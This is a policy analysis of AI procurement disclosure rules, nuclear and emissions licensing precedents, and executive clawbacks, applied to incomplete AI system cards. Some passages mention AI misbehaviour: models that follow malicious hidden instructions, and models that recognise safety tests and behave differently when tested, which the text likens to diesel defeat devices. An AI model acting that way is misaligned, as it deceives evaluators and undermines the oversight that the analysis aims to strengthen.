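The clause grew out of a dispute about political bias. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to buy AI models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The order's two "unbiased AI principles" were that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and be ideologically neutral. The order also told agencies to charge vendors for *decommissioning costs*, the customer's costs of removing and replacing a system, if they terminated a contract because the vendor failed to fix a breach in a reasonable time.

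In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, told agencies to obtain documents such as system cards from vendors and to revise their purchasing policies. Rules meant to check a model's neutrality therefore also gave agencies a claim to information about its safety.

GSA published drafts of the clause in March and June 2026 and issued the final text on 28 September. The final text is a *class deviation*, a departure from GSA's normal regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Officials must include the clause in new GSA solicitations that meet its conditions and may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

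The clause applies if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature", and government data go directly into the model or come out of it. A chatbot for an agency's staff would normally meet both conditions. A consultancy that uses a model internally to draft a report for the agency normally would not. If the conditions aren't met, the clause automatically drops out of the contract. The June draft covered any contract in which a model would process government data, and sellers complained that officials would add the clause everywhere as a precaution.

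The clause overrides conflicting terms in the seller's commercial agreements, according to Mondaq (2026). A developer therefore cannot use its standard terms of service to avoid a notice deadline.

### What sellers must disclose

Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that sellers must provide documents and testing methods connected with the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA cut the principles themselves from the final text. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), listed what officials had in mind: system cards, known biases, limitations, performance metrics and anything else the government needed to evaluate the system's risks.

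Both drafts limited requests to existing commercial documents, so a seller did not have to run a test it had skipped. The June draft also exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets. Officials have to know what to ask for, as with the European Commission's requests for information.

However, sellers must disclose some facts without being asked. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of the deadlines for doing so, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* gives the deadline for disclosing weakened safeguards.

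| What happens | When the seller must notify the government |
|---|---|
| It plans a material change, such as replacing the model | 30 calendar days before |
| The model's developer announces that it will retire the model | Within 5 business days of the developer's notice |
| A material change weakens the safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less accurate | Within 7 calendar days |
| It learns of a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of actual knowledge |
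| It discovers a security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

The seven-day rule is the closest the clause comes to a duty to correct a system card, but it covers only changes. Suppose a seller discovers in March that its model has always followed malicious instructions hidden in documents. The model has not changed, so the seven-day rule does not apply. The seller would have to notify the government only if the flaw, or the seller's earlier failure to disclose it, amounted to a material violation.

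The 72-hour rule for violations also depends on "actual knowledge". The June draft required notice of "any known non-adherence". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that sellers would have to report trivial paperwork errors. The word "material" addresses that objection. But a seller that never compares its disclosures with its test records may never acquire actual knowledge. New York's reporting deadline leaves less room for delay because it starts at reasonable belief, and the defence pricing law does not require actual knowledge.

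### Testing and suspension

The government can run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, so it does not have to rely on the seller's documents. These tests could reveal a weakness that the seller did not disclose. They would not show whether the seller knew about it, so an agency would still need internal records to bring a fraud case.

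Sellers disliked the secrecy of these tests. Under the June draft, the government had to explain its methods only if it relied on them to terminate a contract. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology companies, argued that its members would have to build models without knowing how officials would judge them. It accepted that publishing the exact tests would let companies train their models to pass, and asked instead for a general description, fixed when the contract is signed. That compromise is reasonable because a seller can prepare for a test of hidden instructions without seeing the documents that contain them.

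The final text also lets the government suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension until the seller fixed its performance problems, which implied that suspension required such problems. This power resembles California's power over Cruise's permits, but it covers only the government's own use of the model, so the developer can keep selling to everyone else.

The breadth of the power worries civil-society groups. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should test models for bias but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the final text as much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but still thought an official could use the remaining wording to pressure a vendor.

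### Decommissioning costs in three texts

The March draft made a seller liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs" if an agency terminated the contract for cause because the seller had failed to comply with the unbiased AI principles. It did not cap these costs and gave the seller no time to fix the problem, although the president's order had called for a reasonable period.

GSA's June draft made the seller liable only if it failed to fix the problem after specific written notice. It also required the government to disclose enough about its finding for the seller to respond. This draft included a cap, set as a percentage of the contract's value, but left the percentage blank for each contracting officer to fill in.

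FedScoop reports that the final text sets the cap at 25% of the affected task or delivery order. GSA also replaced the principles with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the changes showed how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was.

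Suppose an agency places a $20 million order for a system that answers questions from the public. It later terminates the order for cause and spends $8 million moving its data, rebuilding its connections to other software and installing a replacement. If the full $8 million counts as reasonable decommissioning cost, the three texts would divide it as follows.

| Text | Cap | Seller pays | Agency bears |
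|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | None | $8 million | Nothing |
| June draft, if the officer had written 10% | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| June draft, if the officer had written 50% | $10 million | $8 million | Nothing |
| Final text | $5 million | $5 million | $3 million |

The June figures assume that the order is the whole contract. If it were one of five equal orders under a $100 million contract, 10% of the contract would also have covered the full $8 million. Basing the cap on the order makes the seller's risk smaller and easier to predict.

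The remaining $3 million could make an agency reluctant to terminate. The agency might recover some of it as ordinary damages. According to Mondaq, the clause supplements the government's standard terms for commercial purchases, which preserve the government's other legal remedies after a termination for cause. The seller would presumably reply that the parties had agreed to cap this cost at $5 million.

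A percentage cap also works badly when the price is low. In 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 each. Under the cap, an agency that had built its daily work around ChatGPT at that price could have recovered at most 25 cents.

The amount a seller owes depends on how hard its system is to remove, not on how serious its breach was. This gives sellers some reason to make removal easy, which fits the clause's requirement that they let the government export its data in standard formats. But it gives them little reason to be more candid, since a company that hid a very bad test result could owe nothing if the agency had barely started using the model.

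### Who should answer for the model

The hardest argument over the clause was about who should be liable when one company builds a model and another sells the product that contains it. Sellers generally wanted other companies in the supply chain to be liable.

Palantir, which sells data software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform to standards for models it does not control, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause limited mainly to model developers. But Nvidia, which publishes models that anyone can download, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", because a publisher may never see any government data.

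GSA accepted much of Nvidia's argument. Subcontractors now have to meet the clause's requirements only if they handle government data. The company that signs the contract is still responsible for the whole system, even if it cannot see inside the model.

The Coalition, whose members sell commercial products to the government, also objected to decommissioning liability because the blank cap kept bidders from calculating their risk and the draft set no deadline for fixing a problem. It proposed a standard cap and a deadline of 30 or 60 days. The Association for Competitive Technology predicted that companies would add the risk to their prices and that small firms without large legal departments would stop bidding. It also feared that officials would use vague standards to punish a company they disliked, and cited the Department of War's legal dispute with Anthropic as evidence that this could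 happen.

The fixed cap addresses the first objection well. A bidder that estimates a 2% chance of owing the full $5 million can cover the expected penalty by adding $100,000, or 0.5%, to a $20 million bid. The cap does less to address the fear of political punishment, because an agency can still suspend the model without paying anything.

GSA told Will that it had tried to reduce duplicated work, clarify the seller's duties and make the clause more workable for commercial companies. The clause also serves an older federal aim of keeping agencies from becoming dependent on one supplier, partly by letting the government recover the cost of leaving.

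### A price reset for missing evaluations

None of this changes what the agency paid. Suppose a seller leaves out a bad test result, but the model works well enough that the agency keeps it. Because the agency has not terminated the contract, it has no decommissioning costs to recover. The defective pricing law covers cost data, not test results, and the False Claims Act does not cover an honest omission.

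The Code of Federal Regulations already includes a GSA clause for a different kind of omission, called "Price Adjustment—Failure to Provide Accurate Information". It lets the government reduce a price that was too high because the seller gave inaccurate or incomplete information, typically about its discounts to other customers.

A similar term could cover evaluations. The version below is this report's own illustration, and no agency uses it.

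1. **Certificate.** In its request for bids, the agency lists the subjects it cares about, such as hidden instructions or invented facts. On the day the parties agree the price, the seller certifies that it has disclosed every result it holds on those subjects for the model it is selling. If it has not tested a subject, it says so. It certifies again whenever it replaces or materially changes the model.
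2. **Audit right.** Until three years after the final payment, an independent reviewer can compare the certificate with the seller's test records.
3. **Price reset.** If a result was missing, the price falls to what the agency would have paid with that result, and the seller refunds the difference with interest. The agency does not have to prove that anybody knew.

### Pricing a missing result

A missing test result has no obvious dollar value, unlike a missing supplier's quotation. It would be simpler to put the prices in the contract than to ask a judge to work out what the agency would have paid. In court, the agency would have an interest in exaggerating how much the missing result mattered, much as a British insurer does with undisclosed facts after a fire. A $20 million order might include this schedule for hidden instructions.

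| Share of attacks that succeed in the seller's worst valid test | Price |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | $20 million |
| 2% to 10% | $17 million |
| Above 10% | $14 million |
| Not tested | $14 million |

In the earlier example of the omitted sixth test, 12 of 100 attacks succeeded. Once a reviewer found that result, the price would fall to $14 million, and the seller would refund $6 million plus interest. If staff had hidden the result deliberately, the government could also seek triple damages under the False Claims Act, so the contract term does not need its own penalty for fraud.

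The last row matters most because under it, a seller that does not test receives the same price as one with a bad result. Otherwise, the cheapest way to comply would be to run no tests, since a company cannot omit a result it does not have. A seller that finds the weakness and fixes it before the sale can earn $6 million more.

The dollar amounts would be somewhat arbitrary, and a badly designed schedule could reward the wrong tests. Sellers would at least know the amounts before they bid, unlike under the June draft, which left the cap blank. A bigger weakness is that a seller could run one easy test and truthfully certify a result of 1%. The reset would not apply because nothing would be missing. The agency would have to use its right to test before it agreed on the price, not only after delivery.

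### Trade secrets

Sellers would object that a complete list of failures could help competitors and attackers. The objection has some merit for details such as the exact wording of a successful attack, which others could reuse. It is a much weaker argument for withholding the test results, because an agency cannot set a fair price for a model without knowing its weaknesses.

The certificate could therefore give the subject, a short description of the method, the date and the success rate, and the agency could keep it confidential. The reviewer would read the underlying transcripts at the seller's offices, as auditors may have to under the Illinois law, and tell the agency only which results were missing. The June draft's exemption for trade secrets would need a limit, because sellers who could classify a failure rate as a trade secret could omit the results that would reduce the price.

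### Resellers

A company that sells another developer's model may have none of the developer's test results, so its certificate could be honest but contain almost no information. Requiring the seller to certify the developer's records would be unfair, because the seller cannot check them.

The June draft let a seller rely on a signed statement from the developer, but the Coalition replied that the largest developers offer fixed terms and do not sign statements for individual contracts. It suggested that GSA negotiate directly with those developers and publish a list of the ones it had accepted. That approach would suit the price reset, because each developer could file one certificate per model with GSA and every reseller could refer to it.

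Somebody would still have to pay the refund. Suppose a reseller receives the $20 million and pays the developer $5 million for use of the model. If the developer omitted the sixth test, the $6 million refund would be more than it earned from the order, and few developers would agree to pay all of it. The reseller did nothing wrong, but it received $20 million for a system that the schedule values at $14 million. Splitting the refund in proportion to what each company kept would cost the developer $1.5 million and the reseller $4.5 million. That split is defensible as a price correction, but it puts most of the cost on the company that could do least to prevent the omission. A fairer rule might take the developer's whole $5 million first and only the remaining $1 million from the reseller, although developers would then charge resellers more for federal work.

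With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, there may be no developer to sign a certificate or receive any of the money. But the seller has the model and can run the tests the agency lists. Small firms often build specialised products on such models because they cannot afford to train their own, and the cost of testing could keep them from bidding. GSA could run the tests for them, since it already claims the right to test whatever it buys.

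## Approvals granted on incomplete filings: a nuclear plant and diesel engines

The GSA clause protects an agency that has already bought a model. Nuclear plants and diesel engines are checked earlier, because an American company needs a federal regulator's approval before it builds the plant or sells the engine. The regulator relies heavily on what the applicant tells it. If the application turns out to be incomplete, the regulator can penalise the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

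### The fault at North Anna

Around 1970, the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) sought permission to build four reactors at North Anna, in rural Virginia. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose licensing work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, wanted to know about geological faults there because movement along a fault can damage a reactor.

In 1970 a geology professor at a local college told VEPCO's engineer on the site that he saw signs of serious faulting. The engineer did not realise how much this mattered or tell his superiors, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975). VEPCO also withheld reports by its own geology consultant. In April 1973, about a week after it finally began studying the fault, the company filed a safety report stating that faulting at the site was "neither known nor is it suspected".

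A citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, complained that August. Investigators confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. In June 1974 the regulator concluded that the fault was inactive and posed no danger, and let construction continue.

### Silence as a false statement

The Atomic Energy Act allows the regulator to revoke a licence or impose a fine for a "material false statement". VEPCO argued that it had believed everything it said. In September 1975 a licensing board agreed that the company had not meant to deceive, but still found that it had made twelve material false statements. The board reasoned that a fine may not deter an innocent act, but can deter ignorance by giving a company a reason to gather information more carefully.

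The board also held VEPCO responsible for what its engineer had heard. Otherwise a company could escape liability whenever an employee or contractor failed to pass on bad news. It treated omissions as false statements because the regulator could not review a site independently without the facts. A missing fact was material if a member of the regulator's staff would or should have considered it, even if it would not have changed the decision.

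In 1976 the Commission reduced the number of false statements from twelve to seven and the fine from $60,000 to $32,500, but it kept the rule that honest belief is no defence. VEPCO and the Coalition both appealed. In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Commission completely. By then all sides agreed that VEPCO had believed its statements. The court accepted that a company can be liable without knowing that a statement is false, and that silence on a major licensing issue can count as a false statement.

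The court was more lenient about opinions. It let the Commission clear VEPCO on two charges that concerned a consultant's opinion, because the consultant sincerely held it and had investigated competently. A company could still be liable for an opinion that nobody held, or for a false fact presented as an opinion. The equivalent for a system card would be strict liability for errors in test results and a gentler standard for the conclusions experts draw from them. American defence pricing law similarly separates facts from judgements.

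The Justice Department had recommended in 1977 against prosecuting VEPCO under the criminal false-statements law, which does require knowledge. The Fourth Circuit considered that recommendation irrelevant to a civil fine.

### A small fine and an unused power

The original $60,000 fine was the maximum of $5,000 for each of twelve statements. The largest total the regulator had previously imposed in fines was $5,000. But VEPCO had already invested $600 million in the site, so even the original fine was 0.01% of that. The company planned to recover the fine from its electricity customers until the board forbade it.

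The board could have suspended the construction permits but declined because the fault was inactive, the public would need the electricity and VEPCO had not deliberately broken the rules. The Environmental Law Reporter called these reasons weak and suggested that the real one was the $600 million. Its criticism of the first reason is convincing. VEPCO did not know that the fault was harmless when it failed to report it, so the board gave the company credit for luck. The lack of intent is a better reason for a lighter sanction.

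Cruise lost its permits within weeks of its omission. Its cars could stop at once, and few people depended on them. A regulator will find it harder to halt a half-built power station or an AI model that thousands of businesses already use, so the power to withdraw approval becomes less effective as investment and the number of customers grow.

### The rule since 1987

After the North Anna case, the Commission applied the term "material false statement" to honest errors as well as lies, though most people took it as an accusation of lying. The Commission came to think that fear of the label could make companies less willing to volunteer information. Some members of the public argued instead that the stigma gave companies a reason to report promptly.

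The Commission sided with the companies on the label but not on the duty. In December 1987 it approved a rule whose text accompanies a memorandum by its secretary, Chilk (1987), in *Staff Requirements*. The Commission would reserve the label for egregious cases, normally those with some element of intent, and would punish other errors under the new rule. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), known by its number as 10 CFR 50.9, contains two duties:

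- Information that a company gives the regulator, or has to keep for it, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects".
- A company must tell the regulator within two working days when it identifies information with a significant implication for public safety, unless another rule already requires a report.

Only the second duty depends on what the company has understood. Companies had complained that this duty was too vague and that cautious firms would send the regulator too much paperwork. The Commission answered that a company has to report only what it has recognised as significant, and does not have to guess what officials will consider important.

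At North Anna, the engineer did not see the significance of the professor's warning, so his silence in 1970 might not have broken the second duty. The statement in the 1973 safety report would have broken the first duty regardless of what anyone understood. A company can therefore delay a report by failing to think about what it knows, but that failure does not excuse a false statement in a report it files.

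### How intent changes the penalty

The NRC's Enforcement Policy ranks violations from level IV, the least serious that it normally records, up to level I. The level for an omission depends on what officials would have done with the full facts and, again, on the company's state of mind.

| What the NRC would probably have done with the full facts | Honest omission | Deliberate omission, or careless disregard |
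|---|---|---|
| Halted the activity or taken other immediate action | Level II | Level I |
| Reconsidered its position or made substantial further inquiries | Level III | Level II |

"Careless disregard" here means something close to recklessness. The 1987 text describes it as worse than simple negligence.

The NRC considers fines for violations at levels I to III. A company that commits an unintentional level III violation normally receives a notice without a fine if it has had no serious enforcement action against it in the previous two years and promptly fixes the problem. In other cases, the company may pay nothing, a standard amount or double that amount, depending on whether it gets credit for finding the problem itself and on how well it fixes it. Officials can depart from this formula.

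Under the policy, the NRC will generally take no action over an error if the company promptly finds and corrects it before the NRC relies on the information or questions it. Once the NRC has relied on the information, some action normally follows even if the company corrects it. The policy also has a rule that would be useful for AI. If information was accurate when the company submitted it, but new facts or better technology later prove it wrong, the company normally escapes a citation, provided it corrects the record when it learns of them.

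Suppose a developer honestly reports that its model cannot help with a dangerous task, and a year later better prompting shows that it can. Under the nuclear approach, the developer would avoid a penalty if it updated its report and could face one if it did not. SB 53 would probably excuse the original statement too, but without requiring the update.

The maximum nuclear fine in 2026 is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*. The NRC does not automatically add up the days, but it may do so when a company knew of a violation of at least level III, had a clear opportunity to correct it and failed to. A 90-day concealment could therefore cost up to about $33.5 million, while an accidental omission of the same length would normally count once. The FRONTIER bill does not distinguish between concealment and accidental omission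 when counting days.

### The companies that supply the applicant

The first duty covers companies that hold or apply for a licence. Much of the technical information comes from suppliers, who can submit "topical reports" for several plants to rely on. In 2013 James Lieberman, who had run the NRC's enforcement office, petitioned the agency to hold these suppliers to the same standard. He objected that they were held responsible only for deliberate errors (Schneidmiller, 2019, *NRC Terminates Rulemaking on Regulatory Application Accuracy*).

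The Commission rejected the idea in 2019 by three votes to one. It had found only one case of seriously wrong information in a topical report that earlier rules did not address, and Commissioner Annie Caputo trusted staff reviewers to catch errors. Jeff Baran dissented, calling the gap an obvious loophole. Caputo's argument depends on expert reviewers who read everything, which no AI regulator has. *Completeness and accuracy of information*, a section of newer reactor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, does extend the strict duty to firms that hold or seek approval for a reactor design.

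An AI law would have the same gap if it made only the last company in the chain responsible for a complete filing, because the developer with the test records could make careless mistakes without penalty.

### What an engine certificate covers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves engines by issuing a *certificate of conformity*. Under the Clean Air Act, a manufacturer cannot sell a new vehicle or engine in the United States unless a certificate covers it. The manufacturer applies separately for each group of similar engines and each model year, and it supplies most of the test data itself.

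Modern engines use software to adjust their pollution controls to conditions such as temperature and speed. Regulators call each of these functions an *auxiliary emission control device*, even though it may be only a few lines of code. Some serve a good purpose, such as protecting a cold engine from damage. Others are *defeat devices*, which weaken the pollution controls in ordinary driving without a permitted reason.

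Officials can tell a permitted device from a defeat device only if they know about the software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required vehicle makers to list every device, the conditions it sensed and what it controlled. Manufacturers also had to justify in detail any device that made the pollution controls less effective, and explain why each device was not a defeat device. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, engine makers applying for approval are to count devices that activate or adjust differently as separate devices.

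An omission from this list leads to a penalty in four steps:

1. The certificate covers only engines that match the application in all material respects.
2. An engine with an undescribed device does not match, so the certificate does not cover it.
3. Selling an engine without a certificate is illegal, whether or not the seller intended to break the law.
4. Each vehicle or engine sold counts as a separate violation.

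Congress set the maximum fine for failing to obtain a valid certificate at $25,000 per vehicle, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled it. This violation requires no proof of knowledge. The statute's separate ban on defeat devices applies if the company knew or should have known what the part was for, but its maximum fine is only a tenth as high.

### Cummins

Cummins, an engine maker, obtained the certificates for the diesel engines in Ram 2500 and 3500 pickup trucks. In January 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.675 billion civil penalty, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. The EPA's *2024 Cummins Inc. Vehicle Emission Control Violations Settlement* (2024) divides the trucks into two groups.

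| Model years | Trucks | What the government alleged | Remedy on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2019 | 630,000 | Defeat devices, which Cummins had also not disclosed | Recall and new software |
| 2019–2023 | About 330,000 | Undisclosed devices only | None |

The EPA's answers to truck owners confirm that the second group of trucks contained software the government had not known about but needed no recall. The only alleged violation for those trucks was in the application. They resemble an AI model that performs safely even though its developer left a required test out of the filing.

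The government announced a single sum, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for undisclosed software. The amounts per vehicle give some indication. Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler had both used defeat devices. According to Fortune (2024), Volkswagen agreed to $1.5 billion in civil payments in 2017, and Fiat Chrysler agreed to a $305 million civil penalty in 2019.

| Company | US vehicles | Civil payment | Payment per vehicle |
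|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins | 960,000 | $1.675 billion | About $1,700 |
| Volkswagen | About 590,000 | $1.5 billion | About $2,500 |
| Fiat Chrysler | Just over 100,000 | $305 million | About $3,000 |

Cummins paid the most in total but the least per vehicle. If the whole penalty were for the 630,000 trucks with defeat devices, it would be about $2,700 per truck, close to what the other two paid per vehicle. The devices that were merely undisclosed may therefore have added very little to the penalty. The case shows that regulators will allege a violation for a pure omission, but it is poor evidence that they will impose a heavy fine for it.

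Cummins also paid far less than the maximum. At $25,000 per truck, before any adjustment for inflation, the limit for 960,000 trucks would have been $24 billion. Under the statute, judges must consider the gravity of the violation, the money the company saved, its record, its efforts to repair the damage and its ability to stay in business. Even so, such a large maximum gives the government a strong position in negotiations.

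About $1.642 billion of the penalty was for breaches of the Clean Air Act, and California's air regulator received $164 million of that (Meisenbach, 2024). The remaining $33 million settled claims under California law. Cummins also had to repair at least 85% of the recalled trucks within three years and pay for projects to offset their pollution, including replacing 27 old locomotive engines. The repairs and projects would cost about $326 million more. Unlike a fine paid to the Treasury, the offsets compensate for the extra pollution.

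The Republic's *Cummins agrees to pay nearly $1.7B to settle federal Clean Air Act* quotes Cummins as saying it had "seen no evidence that anyone acted in bad faith". California Attorney General Rob Bonta said Cummins had knowingly harmed people's health. Because the certificate rule requires no proof of intent, the two sides could settle without resolving that disagreement.

### How the EPA found the software

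The certificate process did not reveal the undisclosed devices. According to the Justice Department's announcement of the settlement, the EPA had warned manufacturers in 2015 that it would start running special tests that departed from the standard driving cycle but still reflected normal use. In 2018, such tests showed that Ram trucks ran their full pollution controls under the official test conditions and weaker ones at other times.

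Language models that recognise safety evaluations create a similar problem for testers, and unpredictable tests are a sensible response to both problems. Both are a stronger argument for keeping the GSA's tests secret than the agency's critics acknowledged. Cummins could have listed what its engine software did, because engineers wrote it. But a model's tendency to behave differently under test usually emerges during training, and its developer may not know about it.

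### Volkswagen

In the Volkswagen case, the deception was clearly intentional. Its engineers designed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test, ran the pollution controls fully during the test, and reduced them on the road. University researchers noticed the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions from moving cars. The company gave regulators false explanations for more than a year before it admitted the truth.

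Volkswagen said that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty in addition to the $1.5 billion in civil payments. The total was about $7,300 for each affected American car, more than four times what Cummins paid per truck. Most of that difference came from proof of intent. Volkswagen's civil payment alone was only about one and a half times Cummins's per vehicle, even though it also covered customs and financial claims.

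Under the certificate rule, the EPA could establish either company's liability by comparing its engines with its application, without a criminal trial. Intent could then affect the size of the penalty or lead to separate charges.

### What AI law lacks

Strict liability works in these two industries partly because a regulator must approve the product before sale, the application has a required list of contents, and, in the case of engines, there is an obvious unit to count. Most AI law lacks these features.

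Approval gives the regulator something to withdraw and makes clear whose decision a missing fact might have changed. The NRC can ask whether its staff would have halted construction or inquired further. No California regulator approves models, so a court has to imagine how a reader of the system card would have reacted. The EU's AI Office receives a model report but gives no approval either. The European Commission's merger officials do grant approvals, but they have let some stand after companies misled them.

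A law could require approval without asking officials to judge each model's safety. It could forbid large developers to sell access to a model unless a current certificate covers it, and require the regulator to issue one promptly when the filing is complete. If the filing later proved materially incomplete, the certificate would not cover the model. This system would be much less demanding than nuclear licensing, but customers might mistake the certificate for official proof of safety. A small agency would also have to process filings fast enough not to delay harmless models.

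**A defined list** would have to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether an item is missing. SB 53 falls short of this because the developer chooses which assessments to run. A closer equivalent to the engine rules would require a developer to list:

- every test of a dangerous capability that it ran on the model, including tests it abandoned, with the result of each
- every safeguard that changes the model's answers according to who is asking or what the request contains
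- every material difference between the version it tested and the version it sells
- any sign that the model recognised the tests, and how the developer measured this

The first item would cover the omitted test in the earlier example of hidden instructions. A list like this cannot cover abilities that nobody has found. The nuclear rule on new knowledge is a better model for those, because it excuses a report that was accurate at the time but penalises a failure to correct it. A legislature could adopt that rule without creating an approval process.

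**A unit to count** is the hardest feature to transfer to AI. Cummins's engines went into 960,000 trucks, and each truck with a defeat device added some pollution, so a penalty per truck roughly followed both the company's sales and the harm. An AI developer runs one model for all its customers. A fine of $5 for each of 10 million subscribers would come to $50 million, 50 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. That fine would reflect the developer's sales, but a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer that lets anyone download its model for free has no subscribers to count, although it may have exposed the public to the same danger.

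Counting subscribers would therefore make the fine matter to a large company, but it would not measure the risk. A percentage of the model's revenue would be a simpler way to set such a fine, and it would treat a developer with a few large business customers like one with millions of small ones. For freely downloadable models, the law would need a fine that does not depend on the model's revenue, or a nonmonetary penalty.

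## Taking back executive pay

VEPCO, Cummins and Cruise paid their penalties with company money, so the cost fell on shareholders or customers. A clawback instead recovers pay from executives. American law has two clawback rules for executives of public companies: Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2022. Both now apply to Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. But Congress and the SEC designed them for errors in company accounts, and an incomplete system card would almost never trigger either one.

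### Section 304: a year's bonuses and share profits

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 304, which OpenJurist's *15 USC 7243* reproduces, works in four steps:

1. A company has to issue a *restatement*, a correction of accounts it has already published, because the accounts materially broke a financial reporting rule.
2. Misconduct caused the error.
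3. The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the company any bonus, and any other incentive or share-based pay, that they received in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts.
4. They must also hand over any profit they made by selling the company's shares in those 12 months.

The section does not specify whose misconduct triggers repayment. In *SEC v. Baker* (2012), a federal court in Texas agreed with the SEC that the executives need not have done anything wrong, according to a legal commentary on vLex. A chief executive can therefore lose a year's bonus because a regional manager faked sales. The SEC first used the section this way in 2009, against Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, whom it did not accuse of taking part in the fraud. It asked for more than $4 million, and he settled for $2.8 million.

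Jenkins's pay rested partly on false figures, so taking it back is less harsh than it looks. Taking back pay also gives executives a reason to find out what their staff are doing. The licensing board made the same argument for fining VEPCO over an honest mistake.

The amount owed does not depend on the size of the error. The SEC may exempt anyone it chooses, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019). Courts have refused to let shareholders bring these cases themselves, so executives keep their pay if the SEC does not act.

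### Rule 10D-1: three years of excess pay

Congress ordered a broader clawback in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC took twelve years to write the rule. Under Rule 10D-1, companies must recover the pay themselves, and stock exchanges must delist any company that does not adopt a clawback policy and follow it.

The rule applies to any restatement that corrects a material error, and to smaller corrections that would become material if left alone. Nobody has to prove misconduct. The company must recover excess pay from all its executive officers, including those who have left, for the three financial years before it had to restate. The excess is the amount above what the corrected figures would have produced, and the rule covers only pay that depended on a financial measure such as revenue, profit or share price. It doesn't cover salary or shares that an executive receives simply for staying.

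Suppose a chief executive earns a $10 million bonus for 2026 under a formula based on profit. The company publishes its accounts in February 2027 and pays the bonus in March. Later that year she receives $5 million in shares for staying with the company, and makes a $3 million gain by selling older shares. In June 2028 the company discovers that it overstated its 2026 profit. On the corrected figures, her bonus would have been $6 million.

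| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | $10 million | $4 million |
| Shares for staying | $5 million | Nothing |
| Profit from selling shares | $3 million | Nothing |
| Total | $18 million | $4 million |
| Proof of misconduct | Needed, by anyone at the company | Not needed |

Any repayment under Section 304 would count towards what she owes under the company's policy. The $4 million she owes is calculated before tax, so she has to repay even the part she may already have paid in tax. If the company had restated its accounts in 2030 instead, Rule 10D-1 would have covered 2027 to 2029 and she would have kept the whole bonus.

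The rule works much like the remedy for defective pricing, since it puts the company roughly where correct figures would have left it. Section 304 leaves the executive far worse off than correct figures would have.

Under Rule 10D-1, boards can forgive a debt only if collecting it would cost more than the amount owed, or in a few cases involving foreign law or pension plans. The company may not reimburse the executive or pay for insurance against the loss.

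The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, put the agency's executive-pay rules up for review in 2025, and the questions for a public roundtable that June covered clawbacks. The SEC could narrow the parts of the clawback rule that it added itself, such as the treatment of smaller corrections. It could not shorten the three-year period or add a misconduct requirement on its own, because Congress set the period in the statute and made recovery mandatory even without misconduct.

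### Why an incomplete system card does not count

Both rules apply only after a company restates its accounts. Suppose a developer leaves out of its system card a test in which the model helped someone make a pathogen. The omission doesn't change how many subscriptions the developer sold or at what prices, so its accounts are correct. If California later fines it $1 million, it will normally record the cost in the year the fine becomes likely, without restating earlier accounts.

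A missing result could change a company's accounts if a customer's price depended on it. In the earlier example of a price schedule for hidden instructions, a seller that left out its worst result would have overstated its revenue by $6 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so an error of that size would be about 0.04% of its quarterly revenue and would not lead to a restatement.

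Listed companies also tell investors about their main risks in a separate part of their filings. An omission there can lead to a lawsuit, like the one over Cruise, but it doesn't trigger a clawback because it doesn't change any financial figures.

These descriptions leave out a lot. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved and sorted the risks into 24 types. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. With seven broad categories instead, the share was still 42%. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news. Only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its wording to refer to the incident.

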